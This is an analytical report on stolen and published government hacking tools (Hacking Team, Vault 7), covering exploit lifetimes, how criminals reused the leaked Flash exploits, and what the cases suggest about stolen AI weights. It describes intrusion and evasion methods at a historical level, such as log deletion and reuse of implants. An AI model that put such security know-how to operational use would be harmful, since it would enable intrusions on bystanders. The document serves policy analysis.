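# Stolen government hacking tools published online, from Hacking Team to the Shadow Brokers, and what they suggest about stolen AI weights

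## What the stolen tools were and what a thief can do with them

Between 2015 and 2017, three large collections of secret hacking tools were published online. One belonged to Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. The other two belonged to US agencies, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. WikiLeaks published the CIA's material under the name Vault 7, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's. In May 2017, one of the NSA's tools helped spread WannaCry around the world. WannaCry was a worm, a program that moves from machine to machine without anyone opening a file.

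These thefts are relevant to AI because model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run a trained model, are also valuable files that a thief can copy. A company or government deciding how heavily to guard weights needs some view of what a thief would do with them. A thief could run the model in secret, which gives it to one more actor, or publish it, which makes it available to everyone with no way to recall the copies. How much a policy can rely on keeping a model in few hands depends partly on which is more likely. The stolen hacking tools provide a few cases of people who faced the same choice, but the comparison is imperfect because patches can stop a hacking tool from working but not a copied model.

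### Vulnerabilities, exploits and implants

Suppose a company has sold a million front-door locks of one model, and lifting the handle sharply opens the door without a key. That flaw is a vulnerability, and the technique or tool used to open the door through it is an exploit. While the company does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. Once the company finds out, it can send every customer a replacement part, called a patch, which protects only the houses where somebody fits it. An implant is something the burglar leaves inside, such as a hidden microphone, and fitting the new part afterwards does not remove it.

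Software flaws can be just as mundane. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the example of software that should fetch a picture but returns an executable program because it doesn't check the file type. Few flaws are that convenient for an attacker, and a working exploit often chains several vulnerabilities together, so losing one can disable the whole exploit.

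An exploit provides the first access to a target's computer, and an implant then keeps that access and does the spying or damage, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND. An unreliable implant can crash the computer and spoil a sensitive operation. Implants are also hard to maintain, and one estimate in the study puts their price at $1 million each.

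### Who makes the tools

State tools are the exploits, implants and surveillance software that governments make or commission. Agencies such as the NSA and the CIA employ their own programmers and also buy from contractors, which range from firms with a handful of researchers to divisions of large defence companies. Police forces and intelligence services without such resources can buy a finished surveillance package from a private vendor, which was Hacking Team's business.

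Few people can reliably write exploits of the highest quality. Ablon and Bogart collected estimates from people in the trade that ranged from 300 to 3,000 researchers. The United States and its allies bought from about two dozen companies, many of which made most of their money from consulting and security testing.

Some sellers lease an exploit, typically for about two years and usually to one customer, and keep the intellectual property. The contract lists what the customer may do with the exploit, but the seller cannot enforce it. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties, and that one broker had shared an exploit with his own partners. So the author, a middleman and an agency may all have copies of a "secret" tool on their computers, and a thief can steal whichever copy is least protected.

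### Why secrecy gives an exploit its value

Herr and colleagues compare knowing about a vulnerability to knowing where treasure is buried, except that any number of people can have the knowledge without using it up. The holder can still lose exclusivity, the advantage of having a tool that few others possess. If the software's maker learns of the flaw, it releases a patch, and the exploit then works only on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. This is a heavy loss for a spy, because zero-days are worth their price against careful targets, who install every patch promptly.

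An old exploit can work for a long time against careless targets. Herr and colleagues note that users and organisations often put off patches for months or longer. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) relays the finding that attackers have most success with vulnerabilities in the two years after public disclosure, and that a flaw becomes less useful as owners patch or replace their systems. Publication therefore ends an exploit's exclusivity at once, but the exploit loses its usefulness only slowly, and in the meantime criminals who could never have written it can use it.

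### How long a secret lasts

A thief who wants to keep a stolen exploit runs the risk that someone else will find the same flaw. Until 2017 there was almost no public data on how often that happens to the kind of exploit a government would use. Ablon and Bogart got their data from a group of vulnerability researchers, which they gave the cover name BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for states, and states used many of its products. The group removed 20 to 30 exploits it considered too sensitive, leaving 207 that dated from 2002 to 2016.

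Three analysts spent a week going through the code and the developers' notes to establish when BUSBY had found each vulnerability. They then searched for 30 to 45 minutes per vulnerability, using public databases, mailing lists and other sources, for signs that an outsider had found and disclosed it. In the study, an exploit "died" on the date of that disclosure. Only 127 of the 207 had the dates and clear status needed to calculate a lifetime.

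Many of those 127 exploits were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so averaging only the ones that had become public would have underestimated how long exploits last. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers apply when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Half the exploits stayed secret for at least 5.07 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. The median of 5.07 years is safer to use than the widely quoted average of 6.9 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84). The observed survival curve never reached zero, so to calculate the average the researchers had to fit a mathematical curve and extend it beyond their data.

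The study also estimated the share of a stockpile that outsiders discover and disclose in a given period. The median was 5.76 percent over one-year windows, which the study's headline gives as 5.7. The share was 0.87 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the whole 14 years, so a rediscovery rate means little without a time period. The yearly figure fits only loosely with the average lifetime of 6.9 years, which at a constant risk would mean losing around 13 percent of a stockpile each year, more than double the median. At either rate, most of a stockpile would still be secret after a year.

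The holder also could not easily tell which exploits would last. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe vulnerabilities were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones. Ablon and Bogart's sample was small, though, and they acknowledge that more data might reveal a pattern.

Herr and colleagues found a higher rate. Of 2,679 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library, 340, or 12.7 percent, had at least one independent second discoverer. The share was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android, and two of 57 for OpenSSL. These figures come from the corrected version of October 2017. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, had acknowledged mistakes in the July version, including the counting of duplicate reports from Google's own testing software.

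Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues took flaws that had been reported to the software's maker and checked whether a second party reported the same flaw before the patch came out. Anyone could have found these flaws, and many of the finders were searching the same popular programs, often with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart started with a private collection built for use in operations and checked how much of it had become public. Private exploit developers may search in different places and use different methods than people who report bugs for a reward, which would make the overlap small.

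The RAND sample more closely resembles what a thief of a state's tools would hold, though it is small, secret and drawn from one supplier. Herr and colleagues decline to apply their own rate to an intelligence agency's stock. They do mention one small piece of direct evidence. Of five serious vulnerabilities in the Shadow Brokers' release, attackers had already used one before the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. They warn against relying on that 20 percent figure, because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock the five represented. A government would most like to know how far its secret stockpile overlaps with a rival state's, but neither team could measure that.

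Both studies also describe a period when people searched for flaws with the help of fairly simple automation. VentureBeat reported that in 2026 Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. If such models find old flaws in bulk, a stockpile will become obsolete faster than it did in the RAND data. It is hard to judge how much faster from the successes a developer chooses to announce. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model raised false alarms in its unfiltered output.

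### Four things a thief can do

Someone who has copied a set of state tools can use them, keep them, sell them privately or publish them.

A thief gets the most out of a zero-day by using it, but this takes skill. Ablon and Bogart describe exploits that worked in the laboratory but failed against a real target because the network was busy or the operator did not know the system. Each use also risks a defender noticing, working out what happened and telling the software's maker.

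Keeping the tools takes little effort and leaves the thief's other choices open. A rival intelligence service benefits even from a tool it never uses, since it can study the flaw and protect its own machines. But tools stop working as flaws are fixed, and stolen ones probably stop sooner than the RAND lifetimes suggest. Those lifetimes are for flaws whose owners believed they were still secret, and an owner who discovers a theft can warn the software's maker and have the flaw fixed.

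A thief can, in principle, make money by selling a stolen tool privately. But buyers generally demand exclusivity, which is hard for a thief to promise because the original owner still has the tool and the thief can keep a copy after selling it. The thief must also prove that the tool is real without giving it away. An honest researcher has the same problem with proof, but has a reputation to rely on and can expect to sell to the same few customers again.

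Publishing stolen tools where anyone can copy them destroys most of what a user or seller would want to preserve. It makes sense mainly for someone who wants to affect other people, perhaps by exposing or harming the owner, warning the public, or winning attention. A rival state could also gain from publication. Ablon and Bogart explain that if two opposing stockpiles overlap little, disclosing one side's tools weakens that side's operations and leaves the other side's reserve untouched. They were writing about a government tempted to disclose its own vulnerabilities, but a thief acting for the opponent could have the same effect.

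A thief can also make these choices one after another. Someone may use a tool for a year, fail to sell it and then publish it. Publication has to come last, because nobody can undo it. A less harmful option is to report the flaws quietly to the software's makers, which disarms the tools' owner without arming anyone else. A thief who releases working exploits without doing this first has either accepted the damage to bystanders or not thought about it.

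### Thief and publisher, documents and code

The person who steals files may not be the person who publishes them, and the two acts may be months or years apart. A CIA programmer took the Vault 7 material and WikiLeaks published it, while one hacker claimed to have both stolen and published Hacking Team's files. Nobody has shown in public who took the NSA's tools. A publisher's manifesto is evidence about the publisher but not necessarily about the thief, who could have meant the files for a single buyer and then lost them to a second thief. Asking whether the thief would publish the files therefore covers only some of the ways they could become public.

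A stolen archive may hold documents about hacking tools, such as manuals, lists of targets and internal emails, or working code. Documents can embarrass an agency and help defenders recognise its methods, but a reader cannot break into a computer with a manual alone. Working code can be used the day it is released by people with far less skill than its developers.

The line is less firm for experts. Experienced exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint of a bug in a particular piece of software can be enough for them to find it. BUSBY's researchers then needed a median of 22 days to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. They finished almost a third within a week, though the slowest took 955 days. A skilled attacker can thus turn a detailed document into a working exploit in about a month, which gives defenders roughly that long to get a patch written and installed.

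## 2014 to 2015: an activist publishes the files of Hacking Team

In 2014 a hacker broke into Gamma International, which sold governments spyware called FinFisher, and put about 40 gigabytes of the company's files online. The files included customer lists, price lists, source code and notes on how well FinFisher worked. The hacker used the name Phineas Fisher, a play on FinFisher, and nobody has publicly established the hacker's identity. Some months later Phineas Fisher claimed the attack in a beginners' guide to carrying out similar attacks.

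The next target was Gamma's competitor Hacking Team, a Milan company that was founded in 2003 and had about 40 employees in Italy. Its main product, Remote Control System (RCS), combined an implant with the software that a police force or intelligence service needed to run it. An operator could read a target's email, record Skype calls, log keystrokes and switch on the computer's microphone or camera. According to Motherboard (2016), researchers had documented several cases of customers using the company's tools against journalists, dissidents and activists.

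### The release of July 2015

On the evening of Sunday 5 July 2015, Phineas Fisher used Hacking Team's hijacked and normally quiet Twitter account to post a message that began "Since we have nothing to hide". It linked to about 400 gigabytes of data, practically everything on the company's servers according to Vice's *Hacker ‘Phineas Fisher’ Speaks on Camera for the First Time* (2016). Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility a few hours later. The hacker also tweeted "Gamma and [Hacking Team] down, a few more to go," according to Motherboard.

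A Hacking Team employee replied on Twitter that the attackers' claims were untrue and that the archive contained a virus. The Anarchist Library's *HackBack! Talking with Phineas Fisher* points out that forging that much data would have been almost impossible. Any remaining doubt that the files were authentic soon ended, when Adobe and Microsoft patched flaws that researchers had found in them.

The archive held emails, contracts, invoices and the customer list, which the company had guarded closely. It also held working code, including ready-made installers for RCS and exploits for unpatched flaws. CCDCOE's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, estimates that the archive contained around 80 percent of the source code of the company's spyware. There is no sign that Phineas Fisher warned the makers of the vulnerable software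 beforehand. Adobe credited Google's Project Zero team and the researcher Morgan Marquis-Boire with reporting the first flaw.

### What Phineas Fisher wanted

In April 2016 Phineas Fisher published a second guide, describing the Hacking Team attack and the reasons for it. In the guide, the hacker describes the company as helping governments spy on activists, journalists and political opponents, and only "very occasionally" on criminals and terrorists. Phineas Fisher dedicated it to the victims of a 2001 police raid on a school in Genoa where G8 summit protesters were staying. The hacker told Motherboard that "vigilante" was the wrong word, because vigilantes mean to do the work of the police and the courts, and preferred "anarchist revolutionary".

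Phineas Fisher also wanted to put Hacking Team out of business. Just after the breach, the hacker promised to explain how it was done, after giving the company time to fail to work that out and go out of business. Eight months later Hacking Team was still trading, and Phineas Fisher released the guide "so we can laugh them off the internet for good". This aim helps explain why the release included the source code. The contracts and emails were enough to expose the company's customers, but publishing the code also damaged the product, because rivals could copy it and antivirus firms could learn to detect it.

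Phineas Fisher's third aim was to encourage imitators. The hacker boasted in the guide that one person with 100 hours to spare could undo years of work by a multimillion-dollar company, and ended it by asking readers who would act if they did not. Biella Coleman, a professor at McGill University who studies hackers, told Motherboard that Phineas Fisher had a very good chance of inspiring others. In 2019 the hacker offered up to $100,000 to people who broke into organisations and leaked documents of public interest, so that hackers could earn an income without "selling their work" to the security industry or to criminals. The next year Phineas Fisher claimed to have paid $10,000 to someone who had leaked Chilean military emails.

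No attempt to sell Hacking Team's files is publicly known. Phineas Fisher could surely have found a buyer, since the archive contained several zero-days and most of the source code of a product that governments paid hundreds of thousands of euros to use. The hacker also seems to have been willing to take money, judging by Phineas Fisher's 2019 guide to robbing banks, which came out with a cache of files from a bank in the Cayman Islands. The hacker therefore probably chose not to sell the files, rather than being unable to.

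These are mostly the hacker's own statements, and somebody working for a government could have written the same things as cover. The journalist Joseph Menn argued in his book *Cult of the Dead Cow* that Phineas Fisher was a Russian agent, which the hacker strongly denied. An Italian judge described the motives as "certainly political and ideological". The hacker's conduct fits the judge's view better. After stealing data from Gamma, Hacking Team, a Catalan police union and Turkey's ruling party, Phineas Fisher published anarchist writings and, in several cases, instructions for imitators. Hacking Team's customer list also included a Russian buyer, Kvant, which a Russian agency would have had some reason to keep out of the news. A state could still have been involved, but the public evidence for this is weak.

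Phineas Fisher's 2016 guide withheld the details of one zero-day that had helped the hacker get into the company, because the flaw still had no patch. The hacker may have wanted to protect other users of the same product, or to save the zero-day for another attack. But the hacker had not held back the exploits in Hacking Team's archive.

### How quickly criminals used the exploits

The most dangerous exploits in the archive were for Flash Player, an Adobe program that most web browsers then used to play video and animations. People were spreading word of the first one by the afternoon of Monday 6 July, less than a day after the release, according to a news report copied by Vulners (2015). It used a flaw listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2015-5119. Hacking Team's sample only opened the computer's calculator, a common way to demonstrate an exploit harmlessly, but it came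 with detailed instructions.

Criminals soon replaced the calculator with malware. By the evening of Tuesday 7 July, the French researcher Kafeine and others had found the exploit in three exploit kits, Angler, Neutrino and Nuclear. An exploit kit is a package of attack software that criminals place behind web pages. It checks each visitor's browser for known weaknesses and installs malware through any it finds, so the victim only has to open the page. SecurityWeek's *Flash Player Zero-Day Leaked in Hacking Team Breach Exploited in the Wild* reported that Angler was using the exploit to spread CryptoWall 3.0, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.

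Adobe released a patch on Wednesday 8 July (US-CERT, *Adobe Releases Security Updates for Flash Player*, 2015). The security company F-Secure had seen Flash attacks on its customers rise from 6 July, and Patricia (2015) reported in *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* that they began to decline about two days after the patch. By then three more kits, Magnitude, Rig and HanJuan, had added the exploit.

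A second Flash zero-day, CVE-2015-5122, had been in the same public archive since 5 July, but researchers did not identify it until late on Friday 10 July. Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered (UPDATED)* (2015) reported that Angler was using the exploit on 11 July, Neutrino by 13 July, RIG by 14 July and Magnitude by 15 July. Adobe's patch came out on 14 July, according to Red Hat (2015), and also fixed a third Flash flaw from the archive, CVE-2015-5123. F-Secure recorded another spike in attacks from Angler just as people were installing the first patch.

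Both times, criminals were using the exploit within about a day of its discovery, while Adobe took two days to patch the first flaw and four to patch the second. Hacking Team's suppliers or staff had already built the exploits, which saved the criminals the weeks that BUSBY's researchers typically spent building one. But the size of the archive slowed everyone down. Nobody announced the second flaw for five days, and an attacker who had found it sooner would have had a zero-day to themselves until then.

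Researchers found at least six unpatched flaws in the files, three in Flash, two in Windows and one in Internet Explorer. An attacker could not take over a computer with the first Windows flaw alone, so Microsoft considered it a limited risk. But CISA's *Adobe Flash and Microsoft Windows Vulnerabilities*, a US government alert of 14 July, warned that an attacker could do so by combining it with any of the Flash flaws. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days [updated]* (2015) lists the last of the six under 20 July, more than two weeks after the release.

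### Spies used them too

Several espionage groups began using the Flash exploits at about the same time as the criminals did. *The Italian Connection* (Moran and Koehl, 2015) traced the spread of both exploits among groups that operated independently of each other. One was Wekby, which researchers believe to be Chinese. Just as Adobe was preparing its first patch, Wekby sent emails with the subject line "Important: Flash update", according to the security firm Volexity (reported by SecurityWeek). Another group, Emissary Panda, used a leaked exploit against a financial services firm, whose security provider said it had blocked the attack. On the day Adobe released its second patch, the security company FireEye noticed an attack on organisations in Japan that used one of the two flaws that patch fixed.

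The US government's computer emergency team also warned of three phishing (deceptive email) campaigns against American agencies and companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US CERT*, these attacks used the first Flash flaw 48 hours after it was disclosed. Groups like these can often find or buy their own zero-days, so the leak helped them less than it helped ordinary criminals. It still saved them the cost of an exploit, and because dozens of attackers were using the same code, investigators had less evidence of who was behind a given attack.

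Somebody had apparently been using the first exploit before the leak. Trend Micro linked it to attacks in South Korea and Japan on 1 July, four days before Phineas Fisher released the files. The Hacker News (2015) reports that the code in one such attack closely resembled the code in the archive, and concludes that the attacker had access to Hacking Team's tools. The obvious suspect is a Hacking Team customer, but the attacker could also have got the exploit from its original seller. Hacking Team was known to buy zero-days from outside, and Ablon and Bogart found that the same exploit may pass to several buyers.

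That earlier use matters for counterfactual harm, the damage that would not have happened without the publication. The exploits were already a danger to the people Hacking Team's customers chose to spy on, and the leak led to patches that protected them. But the leak also exposed anyone who browsed the web with Flash during those few days in July, most of whom no government would have targeted. It is unclear how many of them lost files or money. F-Secure counted only attacks that its software detected, so its figures are better evidence of when attacks happened than of how much damage they did. Some victims would have been attacked anyway, since exploit kits also used other flaws.

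### Tools that no patch could disable

The patches did not stop people from using RCS itself, because an implant does not depend on a particular vulnerability. An attacker who can persuade someone to open a file can install it without any exploit. The leaked archive included the Android version of RCS. Trend Micro ranked it among the most sophisticated and professionally developed Android malware ever exposed, and warned that criminals could now adapt it. The archive also contained a component that hid in a computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, and kept the spyware installed.

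The Callisto Group, an espionage group interested in European foreign and security policy, used the leaked Windows tools in attacks. F-Secure's *Callisto Group* (2017) reports that from late 2015 the group sent deceptive emails to obtain people's Gmail passwords. In early 2016 it began using the hijacked accounts to send malware to further targets, who were more likely to trust a message from someone they knew. The malware was Scout, a small program from RCS that takes screenshots, collects basic information about a computer and can install more spyware if the target looks worthwhile.

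The targets included government officials, military personnel, journalists and researchers at think tanks, according to F-Secure's *The Callisto Group*. The British Foreign Office was among them, but F-Secure did not know whether those attacks had succeeded, according to Silicon UK's *Foreign Office ‘Targeted By Sustained Cyber-Attack’*.

F-Secure believed that Callisto had used the leaked installers to set up its own copy of RCS, so the group probably did not need to read the source code. F-Secure told SC Magazine that this was easy because blogs explained the process. RCS was built for police officers and meant to be simple to install and operate, which made it more useful to a thief than most of the raw code in the archive. Callisto could presumably have written or bought something similar to Scout, so the leak may have saved it effort more than it gave it a new ability.

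### What the public learned

The leaked files showed that Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service had bought access to RCS in 2012 for €960,000. In June 2014, a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on Sudan had asked Hacking Team about sales to the country. The company answered in January 2015 that it was not currently selling there, and later said that the panel had no authority over its software because the software was not a weapon.

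Hacking Team had about 70 customers, most of them police forces, military bodies and government agencies. According to the files, its total revenue was more than €40 million. Its customers included government buyers in Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, as well as the FBI and the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The company continued to deny doing anything illegal. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called on the European Commission to investigate whether the company had broken EU sanctions.

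In 2016 the Italian government revoked Hacking Team's global export licence, so the company needed permission for each sale outside Europe. The leak probably contributed to this, but officials had worried about the company before. They had frozen all its exports in autumn 2014 over human rights concerns, then lifted the freeze after the company lobbied them. Exports could also continue under the new rule. Memento Labs (2021), a successor company, wrote in a letter defending its record that it applied for a licence for every contract outside the EU.

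Almost all of this evidence came from contracts, invoices and emails. Phineas Fisher could have published only those and reported the flaws to Adobe and Microsoft, who would have patched them without criminals first having several days to use them. The main argument for also releasing the code is that it hurt the company more. How much good that did depends on whether it stopped the sale of spyware to abusive governments.

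### Memento Labs and Dante

Hacking Team survived the breach, but important employees left and competitors took over much of the market, according to Vice's *Hacking Team's New Owner* (2019). Money from a Saudi investor helped keep it going. In April 2019 the Swiss-Italian company InTheCyber announced that it had bought a majority stake and would merge the two businesses into Memento Labs. When a reporter asked its owner, Paolo Lezzi, whether he was worried that Phineas Fisher might come back, he laughed and said there was "not much damage to make" at that point.

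The new company struggled at first. In 2020 two former employees told Vice that most of the developers had left, partly because Memento had stopped paying salaries, and one of them said that only two remained. Lezzi acknowledged losing 20 people in a year but said that he had 25 left and was hiring. One of the former employees also claimed that the product was still RCS, barely updated since the leak. Lezzi complained that the old management had never properly rebuilt the code after 2015. Also in 2020, Hacking Team's co-founder David Vincenzetti wrote online that the company was "dead". Poor management explains some of this decline, though the company might have withstood it better without the breach.

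Memento nevertheless announced a new surveillance tool, Dante, at a trade conference in 2023. Two years later, the Russian security company Kaspersky published evidence that somebody was using it. In March 2025 Kaspersky had discovered a spying campaign against media outlets, universities, government bodies and other organisations in Russia. The attackers sent fake invitations to a policy forum, and anyone who opened the link in Chrome was infected through a zero-day. While tracing the group's earlier attacks, Kaspersky found more advanced spyware that the group had been using since 2022.

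Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* attributes this spyware to Memento Labs. Its code contained the name "Dante" and a reference to version 2.0, which matched the title of Memento's conference talk. Kaspersky also found many similarities between the spyware and the latest samples of RCS. Those samples indicated that Memento had kept improving the old Hacking Team code until 2022, seven years after Phineas Fisher published it, and had then replaced it with Dante. The evidence for a link to the March 2025 campaign is a little weaker, because Kaspersky did not find Dante there and inferred from shared code and methods that the attackers had used the same set of tools.

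Phineas Fisher therefore did the company lasting harm but did not close it permanently. Its successor developed a new product and found at least one user for it. Governments that wanted spyware in the meantime could go to competitors such as the Israeli firm NSO Group, which was valued at around $1 billion by 2019.

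## 2016 to 2024: a CIA programmer, WikiLeaks and Vault 7

Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole the agency's hacking tools and sent them to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents. WikiLeaks began publishing about ten months later. It released mostly manuals and internal notes and withheld most of the code, whereas Phineas Fisher, who broke into Hacking Team from outside, had personally published that company's files, including its exploits.

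### How Schulte copied the archive

In 2012, Schulte started as a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI), the unit that breaks into foreign computers. The tools he and his colleagues wrote included some for "human-enabled operations", in which a person with access to the target's network helps carry out the attack. For a time he also administered one of the servers on which CCI's developers built their tools.

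*Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the trial evidence about the theft. In March 2016, after Schulte feuded with another developer, managers moved him to a different branch, and he lost control of one project as a result. In April he used his administrator powers to take back control. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered that all the developers' administrator powers be transferred to another division. But Schulte had already secretly opened an administrator session on a server, and it kept working after he lost his powers.

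On 20 April, once the other developers had left the office, he used that session to restore his old privileges, get into the backups and copy CCI's archives. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. Prosecutors said he sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer, using the Tor browser and the Tails operating system, which hide a user's identity and were recommended to leakers by WikiLeaks. By 5 May he had wiped the computer's drives.

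It is still unclear how the files reached WikiLeaks. The national security blog emptywheel's *The Schulte CIPA Transcripts* points out that WikiLeaks' submission system could not have accepted them at the time, and infers that Schulte must have been in touch with WikiLeaks beforehand.

### What the CIA's own investigators found

A CIA task force investigated the loss and reported to the agency's director on 17 October 2017. Its report later became evidence in Schulte's first trial, and US Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Department of Justice, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

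The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) puts the amount stolen at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The investigators could not narrow the range because CCI's development network kept no record of what users did there. The lower figure is less than half the size of the Hacking Team archive.

They described day-to-day security in the unit as "woefully lax". Developers shared administrator passwords, and no effective controls stopped them from copying files to removable drives. Users could access old data indefinitely, and the unit did not restrict most of its sensitive tools to the people who needed them. CCI had also not prepared for the possibility that its tools would become public. The network still met every requirement the CIA had set for it, so the failure extended well beyond one careless office.

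The task force wrote that the CIA did not realise it had lost the data until WikiLeaks announced the loss in March 2017, almost a year after the theft. But unnamed US officials told reporters that month that they had known of a breach since late 2016. Both accounts could be true if the officials suspected a breach without knowing what was missing, but nobody has publicly reconciled them.

The investigators added that if a thief had taken the files for a rival state and never published them, the CIA might still not know. They thought the same was true of most data on the agency's operational systems. The CIA discovered this theft because somebody published the files, so a list of known thefts will overrepresent thieves who publish what they take.

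### What WikiLeaks released

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks published 8,761 documents and files under the title "Year Zero". They described ways to break into iPhones, Android phones, Windows computers and Samsung televisions. One tool, Weeping Angel, made a television appear to be off while its microphone recorded the room, though somebody first had to install the tool with a USB stick. WikiLeaks had removed some identifying information, including that of tens of thousands of CIA targets and attack machines. The Conversation noted at the time that the release contained no code.

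WikiLeaks published 26 batches of CIA material between March and November. By October it had described 35 tools in detail, mostly through user guides and training material. A few batches also contained source code, the human-readable text of a program. On 31 March WikiLeaks released 676 source files for Marble, which scrambled parts of the CIA's malware so that investigators would struggle to understand it or tell who had written it. The files included a program that reversed the scrambling, so they helped defenders recognise CIA malware as well as showing attackers how to disguise their own. In April WikiLeaks added the source code of Scribbles, which hid a tracking device in documents to reveal who had leaked them.

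On 9 November WikiLeaks began a second series, Vault 8, devoted to source code. The first instalment was Hive, the system through which CIA implants sent back stolen data and received instructions. Hive disguised this traffic, partly with forged digital certificates, the electronic credentials used to verify a computer's identity. Help Net Security's *Vault 8* (2017) reported that three of the example certificates in the code impersonated Kaspersky, and that the company's founder had confirmed they were fake and its own keys were safe. Operators needed Hive to manage computers they had already broken into, but could not break into a computer with Hive alone.

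WikiLeaks said it published the *Vault 8* (2017) series to help journalists and forensic experts identify the CIA's infrastructure. It said the code was meant to run on servers the CIA controlled, and that neither Vault 7 nor Vault 8 contained zero-days or similar flaws that others could reuse.

It is unclear how much more WikiLeaks had. In March it claimed that the CIA had lost "the majority of its hacking arsenal", amounting to several hundred million lines of code. A CIA audit later found that the release had compromised 91 of the more than 500 malware tools in use in 2016. WikiLeaks was describing what had been stolen, which can be much more than what is published, while the audit figure covered only the tools compromised by the release. But WikiLeaks had an obvious interest in making its archive sound complete.

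### Why WikiLeaks held code back

In *Vault 7* (2017), its press release for the first batch, WikiLeaks said it would not distribute "armed" cyberweapons until people agreed on how to analyse, disarm and publish them. According to TechTarget, its editor, Julian Assange, said at a press conference that he did not want journalists, WikiLeaks' sources or the wider public to become victims of the weapons.

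This fits WikiLeaks's other stated aims. The press release accused the CIA of building its own version of the NSA with less accountability, and warned that a loose cyberweapon could reach rival states, criminals and teenage hackers within seconds. After that warning, WikiLeaks could hardly release working exploits. But it did not need 26 batches of manuals to start a debate about oversight, and each batch also exposed CIA methods. Assange presumably considered that harm acceptable, or even welcome. By April the CIA's director, Mike Pompeo, was calling WikiLeaks a "hostile intelligence service".

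Withholding the code also made the flaws harder to fix. Experts criticised both WikiLeaks and the CIA for not giving details to the makers of the affected products, and Assange acknowledged that the makers could do little without exact technical information. WikiLeaks then contacted the companies and proposed terms for sharing it. On 19 March it stated that only Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had received information about the flaws, while Google and some others had only confirmed receiving its first message. Assange blamed the delay on the companies' classified work for the US government. But WikiLeaks had received the files in spring 2016, and could have avoided some of the delay by approaching the companies months before it revealed that the flaws existed.

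In the press release, WikiLeaks also said that its unnamed source wanted a public debate about the creation, use and democratic control of cyberweapons. It added that the archive had been circulating among former government hackers and contractors, one of whom had supplied parts of it. The claim about circulation conflicts with the prosecutors' account, in which Schulte, still a CIA employee, copied the files himself and sent them straight to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks may have been trying to hide its source's identity, and its description of the source's motive could have served the same purpose.

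### The trials and the question of motive

FBI agents interviewed Schulte and searched his New York apartment within days of the first release. He denied taking the files. The agents found a large collection of child sexual abuse images on his home computer, and he later stood trial separately over them.

His trial for the leak opened in February 2020. Prosecutors argued that he had wanted revenge on colleagues and managers. His lawyer, Sabrina Shroff, agreed that he was "a pain in the ass to everyone at the CIA", but told the jurors that this did not make him a criminal. After four weeks of testimony and six days of deliberation, they convicted him of contempt of court and of lying to the FBI. They could not agree on the other eight counts, which included the theft and transmission of the files.

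Schulte represented himself at the retrial in 2022. He told the jury that the CIA and FBI had made him a scapegoat, that hundreds of people could have stolen the information, and that "There's simply no motive here", according to TRT World's *Ex-staffer convicted in 'biggest theft' of secret info in CIA history*. The CIA's poor record-keeping gave some support to his claim about access, but the jury convicted him on all nine counts in July. In 2023 the judge, Jesse Furman, threw out an obstruction charge but upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld*.

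The verdict established that Schulte took the files and sent them to WikiLeaks, but not why, since a jury can convict without agreeing on a motive. The evidence for revenge is largely the timing and his behaviour at work. He had accused the other developer of making death threats, and according to trial testimony an internal investigation found no merit in his complaints. He had also sought a restraining order against the man, and his manager said he refused to work from his new desk. The theft came within weeks of the transfer and the warning about his administrator powers. Prosecutors said he wanted to "burn to the ground" the work he had helped to create.

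WikiLeaks gave a different motive, a wish for public debate, but little of what is known about Schulte before the theft supports it. An FBI agent testified that Schulte had searched Google for WikiLeaks only three times before August 2016, and then 39 times between August and the following January. Schulte objected that most of these were visits to Google News, not ordinary searches. Either way, the pattern fits someone waiting for his files to appear better than it fits a long-standing admirer of WikiLeaks. It is not strong evidence, though, because WikiLeaks was constantly in the news during that year's US election campaign.

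His conduct in jail was more dramatic but is weaker evidence about 2016. In 2018 he used smuggled phones to email classified information to a reporter, as part of what he called an "information war" against the government. He wrote that he would try to close embassies and break up diplomatic relationships unless the government paid him $50 billion. By then he had been in custody for months and had new grievances. Still, he responded to them by trying to publish secrets, which resembles what prosecutors said he had done to the CIA.

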